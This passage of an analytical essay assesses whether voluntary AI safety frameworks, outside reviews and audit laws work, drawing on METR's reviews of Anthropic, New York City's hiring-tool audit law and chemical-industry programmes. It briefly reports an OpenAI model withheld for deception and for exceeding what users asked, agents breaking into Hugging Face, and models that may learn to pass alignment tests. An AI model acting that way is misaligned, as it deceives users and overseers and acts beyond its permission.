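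Compliance is also easier when a company can change the standard. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) describes one complaint by Nathan Calvin, a critic of Anthropic, that the company wrote a second, weaker framework for legal compliance, with no binding provisions on how it uses models internally. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, defended the change as necessary flexibility. He also listed decisions that had cost the company money, including strong filters against biological misuse and support for California's SB 53.

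A company that wanted only good publicity would avoid costly decisions, so they are better evidence than promises. But Amodei and Calvin each chose what to put on their lists, so neither list can show how often Anthropic did what its policy required.

### Outside reviews of Anthropic

METR, a non-profit that evaluates advanced AI models, has seen material that Wang's team could not see. Since early 2026 it has published several reviews of how Anthropic assesses its own risks.

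METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* examined Anthropic's February 2026 argument that its models posed a very low risk of catastrophe through automating research. METR, which had some non-public information, concluded that Anthropic's report did not adequately support this claim.

Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) had narrower access for the next review, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They relied entirely on the company's internal report from August and called their review "relatively lightweight". Their best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models low, mainly because the models could not yet do enough damage. They gave less credit to safeguards or training. But they found the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment".

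This is weak support for voluntary safeguards. If a model is safe because it lacks some ability, its safety does not show that the safeguards work, and the reassurance no longer holds once a later model gains that ability.

METR had much fuller access in the autumn, when it received a private version of the August report and extensive internal data. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR again agreed that the risk from Anthropic's July models was low. But it thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold, though it did not find that Anthropic had got this wrong. This matters for compliance because a frontier safety framework cannot work if a developer fails to notice that its model has reached a threshold.

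Anthropic had the right to veto the October review but removed nothing. The published text is critical, so the company evidently tolerates some embarrassment. Readers cannot tell whether other developers have vetoed reviews of their own. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying the evidence could help competitors. Readers can see METR's main conclusions but cannot check much of the reasoning behind them.

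Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, thinks it is premature to talk of "auditing" frontier developers because companies do not make standardised safety claims that an outsider could clearly prove or disprove. Researchers also have no settled way to measure whether a model might undermine human control, and a good score on an alignment test may only mean that the model learned to pass such tests during training. She thinks better access would help METR, but that it would still be making judgements rather than measurements.

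### The model OpenAI did not release

On 28 September 2026 OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. Its head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, explained that the model had shown high levels of deception and had gone beyond what users asked without checking with them (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). The model would have gone into ChatGPT and Codex, the company's programming tool (The News International, 2026, *OpenAI cancels new AI model after troubling behaviour in safety tests*).

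This is the clearest recent case of a developer's own standard stopping a product. No regulator had ordered OpenAI to hold the model back, and a flagship release is very valuable to a company competing with Anthropic and Google. Some of the loss was temporary, since OpenAI released a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November.

It is less clear that the standard was the only cause. By September, OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face, several families and one state had sued the company over ChatGPT, and the White House was about to announce its accord. A company in that position might have held back a deceptive model even without a written policy. Cotra adds that OpenAI and Anthropic reported slowing part of their training to improve safety after the summer's incidents, which suggests that the incidents influenced their decisions.

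An outsider also cannot calculate a compliance rate from one cancelled release. They would need to know how many models fell short of a developer's standards and how many of those the developer released anyway. Companies have little reason to publicise the second number.

### New York City's audit law

Compliance with mandatory rules can also be poor. Since July 2023, New York City has required employers that use certain automated hiring tools to have the tools independently audited every year for race and gender bias. Employers must also publish a summary of the audit and tell applicants about the tool. Fines range from $500 to $1,500 per violation per day.

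Wright and colleagues tested the law in its first months, in *Null Compliance* (2024). They trained 155 students to behave like job seekers and search the websites of 391 employers for up to 30 minutes each. They also asked the employers to correct any mistakes. The final count was:

| | Employers | Published an audit | Published a notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advertising jobs in New York City | 267 | 14 (5%) | 12 (4%) |
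| Not advertising there at the time | 124 | 4 (3%) | 1 (1%) |
| All | 391 | 18 (5%) | 13 (3%) |

Some of these 95% of employers may not have broken the law. Some used no such tool. Others may have notified applicants by email, or hidden the audit in a part of the website that the students did not find. The law covers a tool only if the employer relies on its score alone, gives the score more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule a human decision. Each employer judges for itself whether its process meets this test, so two companies with the same software can reach different answers. Of 26 employers that replied to the researchers, 23 said the law did not apply to them.

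The researchers call this "null compliance", meaning that an outsider can confirm that a company has complied but not that it hasn't. The sample is also unusual because the university drew most of it from companies that had hired its graduates, who tend to go into professional jobs. Employers such as supermarkets and warehouses may behave differently.

The audits that employers did publish look suspiciously good. Only 9 of 386 published impact ratios (a group's selection rate divided by the rate of the most-selected group) fell short of the four-fifths rule. Yet auditors interviewed for a companion study said many tools on the market, perhaps most, would fail. Several had clients who paid for an audit and then decided not to publish it.

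That decision can make financial sense, as an example with invented odds shows. An employer fined the maximum for one violation every day would owe $547,500 a year. Suppose its audit comes out badly. If it publishes the result, it has a 10% chance of losing a $1 million discrimination case, an expected cost of $100,000. If it hides the result, it avoids the lawsuit but has a 5% chance of paying the maximum fine, an expected cost of about $27,000. Hiding is cheaper until the chance of a fine passes roughly 18%, when the employer would do better to publish the result, or to fix or drop the tool. One company in the study told the researchers that it had stopped using its tools for New York jobs in order to comply.

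The city gave employers little reason to expect a fine. The state comptroller reviewed enforcement up to June 2025 and called it "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). City officials had examined the published audits of 32 companies and found one problem, but the comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems in the same audits. When the staff made test calls to the city's hotline about hiring tools, 75% never reached the right department. The department agreed to carry out most of the comptroller's recommendations.

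New York's 5% and the 53% in Wang's study do not show that voluntary promises work better than law, because Wang's team knew that all sixteen companies had signed, whereas Wright's team did not know how many of the 391 employers the law covered. New York's law is better compared with Uber and the voluntary safety reports for self-driving cars. In both cases, companies could decide what to disclose, and the agency in charge rarely checked. The legal duty changed less than it might have because employers controlled the evidence that would have shown a breach.

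### Looking for an effect on harm

No published study has shown that adopting the NIST framework, obtaining ISO/IEC 42001 certification or making a public commitment reduces the harm an organisation's AI does. Wang and colleagues note that little evidence exists on either voluntary or compulsory approaches. Wright's team could not tell whether the New York law had reduced discrimination, increased it or only made it harder to track.

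A repeat of the Gender Shades test found that Microsoft, IBM and Face++ had reduced the gaps in their error rates after the first test publicly named them and reported figures that anyone could check again. This is the closest thing to a positive result, but no voluntary standard was involved.

Comparing adopters with non-adopters would not show whether a standard reduces harm, because organisations choose whether to adopt it. Suppose 100 careful employers each wrongly reject 40 of every 1,000 qualified applicants, and 100 careless ones each reject 100. If 80 of the careful employers and 20 of the careless ones adopt a standard that changes nothing, adopters will wrongly reject an average of 52 per 1,000 and non-adopters 88.

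- Adopters: (80 × 40 + 20 × 100) ÷ 100 = 52 wrongful rejections per 1,000.
- Everyone else: (20 × 40 + 80 × 100) ÷ 100 = 88.

Suppose a standard has no effect, but the employers that adopt it already had 36 fewer wrongful rejections per 1,000 than other employers. Comparing the two groups would make the standard seem to prevent those 36 rejections. This problem is called self-selection, and researchers can reduce it by measuring both groups before and after adoption. If wrongful rejections per 1,000 fell from 52 to 47 among adopters and from 88 to 83 among the others, something other than the standard probably caused the drop. Even if adopters improved more, the standard might not be the reason, because careful employers might have improved faster anyway.

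Selection can also work in the opposite direction. A company with a bad record may join a programme to repair its image or, as in the model of pollution campaigns, to prevent a new law. Members would then look worse than outsiders even if the programme helped them. Economists who study pollution have had to account for both possibilities.

### Responsible Care

The American chemical industry's main trade association adopted Responsible Care a few years after the Bhopal disaster. Members had to accept codes on matters such as preventing pollution, avoiding accidents and informing neighbours. During the programme's first decade, companies reported their own progress and were not required to have an outside auditor check it.

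Andrew King and Michael Lenox studied the programme in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000). They followed about 3,600 plants owned by some 1,500 companies from 1987 to 1996, using the toxic releases that factories must report to the government. They weighted each chemical by its toxicity and compared each plant with others of similar size in the same industry. Companies that polluted more for their size and industry were more likely to join. After joining, members did not improve faster than other companies, and there was some evidence that they improved more slowly.

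These results cannot show what members would have done without the programme, and the weights depend on judgements about how poisonous each chemical is. Shanti Gamper-Rabindran and Stephen Finger (2013) later tried to correct for the fact that firms chose whether to join. They used characteristics of other firms that made a company more likely to join but should not otherwise have affected its pollution. Their study covered 3,278 plants between 1988 and 2001, before the programme required outside certification. They estimated that membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9% compared with similar plants outside the programme.

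However, the same two economists estimated that membership cut the likelihood of an accident by about 69%, using a similar method on 2,963 plants from 1988 to 2005. One plausible explanation is that an explosion destroys the owner's plant and kills its workers, while the neighbours bear most of the harm from routine pollution. A voluntary programme may help a company do what already serves its interests but achieve little where the harm falls on others. Both estimates depend on a correction for self-selection that no one can fully test.

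An AI developer whose model weights are stolen bears much of the loss itself, like an owner whose plant explodes. When a supermarket wrongly rejects applicants, the harm falls mostly on them, much as pollution mostly harms people other than the polluter.

### ISO 14001

ISO 14001 is the environmental counterpart of ISO/IEC 42001. Outside bodies certify organisations against both standards, and each organisation sets its own goals. ISO 14001 therefore puts no limit on pollution beyond requiring a commitment to obey the law.

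In *Green Clubs and Voluntary Governance* (2005), Matthew Potoski and Aseem Prakash tested whether certified facilities complied better with the law. They used government records on more than 3,700 American facilities covered by the Clean Air Act, modelled which ones chose to join, and adjusted the comparison accordingly. They found that certified facilities did comply better. In a second paper that year, on more than 3,000 facilities, they found that certified facilities also reduced their toxic emissions more than the others did.

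The adjustment works only if the model accounts for the reasons plants joined. For example, a new plant manager who cared about the environment might have sought the certificate and cleaned up the plant in the same year, and government records would not show that she caused both. The studies also report averages, so some certified plants may have changed a great deal while others changed only their paperwork.

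### Why the two programmes had different results

The obvious difference between Responsible Care and ISO 14001 certification is outside audit. In the 1990s, a chemical company could ignore Responsible Care and still tell its trade association that it was complying. A factory with an ISO 14001 certificate had to satisfy a visiting auditor and could lose the certificate if it stopped meeting the requirements. Losing it could be expensive, because large customers such as Ford and General Motors had begun to demand certification from their suppliers.

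Audits may not fully explain the difference in results, because the two programmes differed in other ways. Chemical companies had to accept Responsible Care to belong to the association, so some joined for the lobbying or the contacts, whereas factories usually sought ISO 14001 for its own sake or because a customer wanted it. The researchers also measured different things over different years. And Responsible Care seems to have prevented accidents even in years when it did not require outside checks.

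Who pays the auditor may matter as much as whether there is one. Wright and colleagues cite an experiment that Esther Duflo and three other economists ran with 473 industrial plants in the Indian state of Gujarat. The law there already required pollution audits, and each plant chose and paid its own auditor. For a random half of the plants, the researchers assigned the auditors, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund, rechecked some of their readings and later added bonuses for accuracy. These auditors were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant was within the legal limit, and the plants then cut their pollution.

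Random assignment largely removes the problem of self-selection, so this experiment is stronger evidence than either certification study. But it changed several rules at once, so we cannot tell which change had the most effect. It also concerned compulsory audits against fixed limits, not adherence to a voluntary standard.

### From factories to AI

The White House and Seoul commitments resemble early Responsible Care, with public promises, self-reporting and no penalty. ISO/IEC 42001 resembles ISO 14001, which gives some reason to hope that accredited certification will do more than a pledge. Under the September 2026 accord, each developer will hire its own outside auditor, much as the Gujarat plants did before the experiment. The signatories could adopt the experiment's remedy by paying into a common fund and letting someone else assign the auditors.

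The comparison between ISO 14001 and AI standards has limits. ISO 14001 helped factories obey a law that inspectors already enforced, while the EU AI Act's duties for high-risk systems do not apply until December 2027. An employer certified to ISO/IEC 42001 must already obey discrimination law, but it may not know when its CV-screening tool breaks that law. The pollution studies also relied on public records for thousands of factories, and no equivalent records exist of how many applicants, patients or borrowers an AI system has wronged.

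Researchers could create the missing data for CV tools by running the same test applications through products from vendors that plan to seek certification and from vendors that don't, then repeating the test two years later. If vendors agreed to be certified in random order, self-selection would largely disappear.

Catastrophic risks are much harder to study this way. Suppose each of six developers has a 2% chance of a severe incident in a given year, and a voluntary standard cuts that to 1%. The chance that none of them has an incident that year rises from about 89% to 94%. Most years would pass without an incident either way, so it could take decades to notice the difference. Researchers would have to count near-misses instead, but developers do not yet record these consistently with one another.
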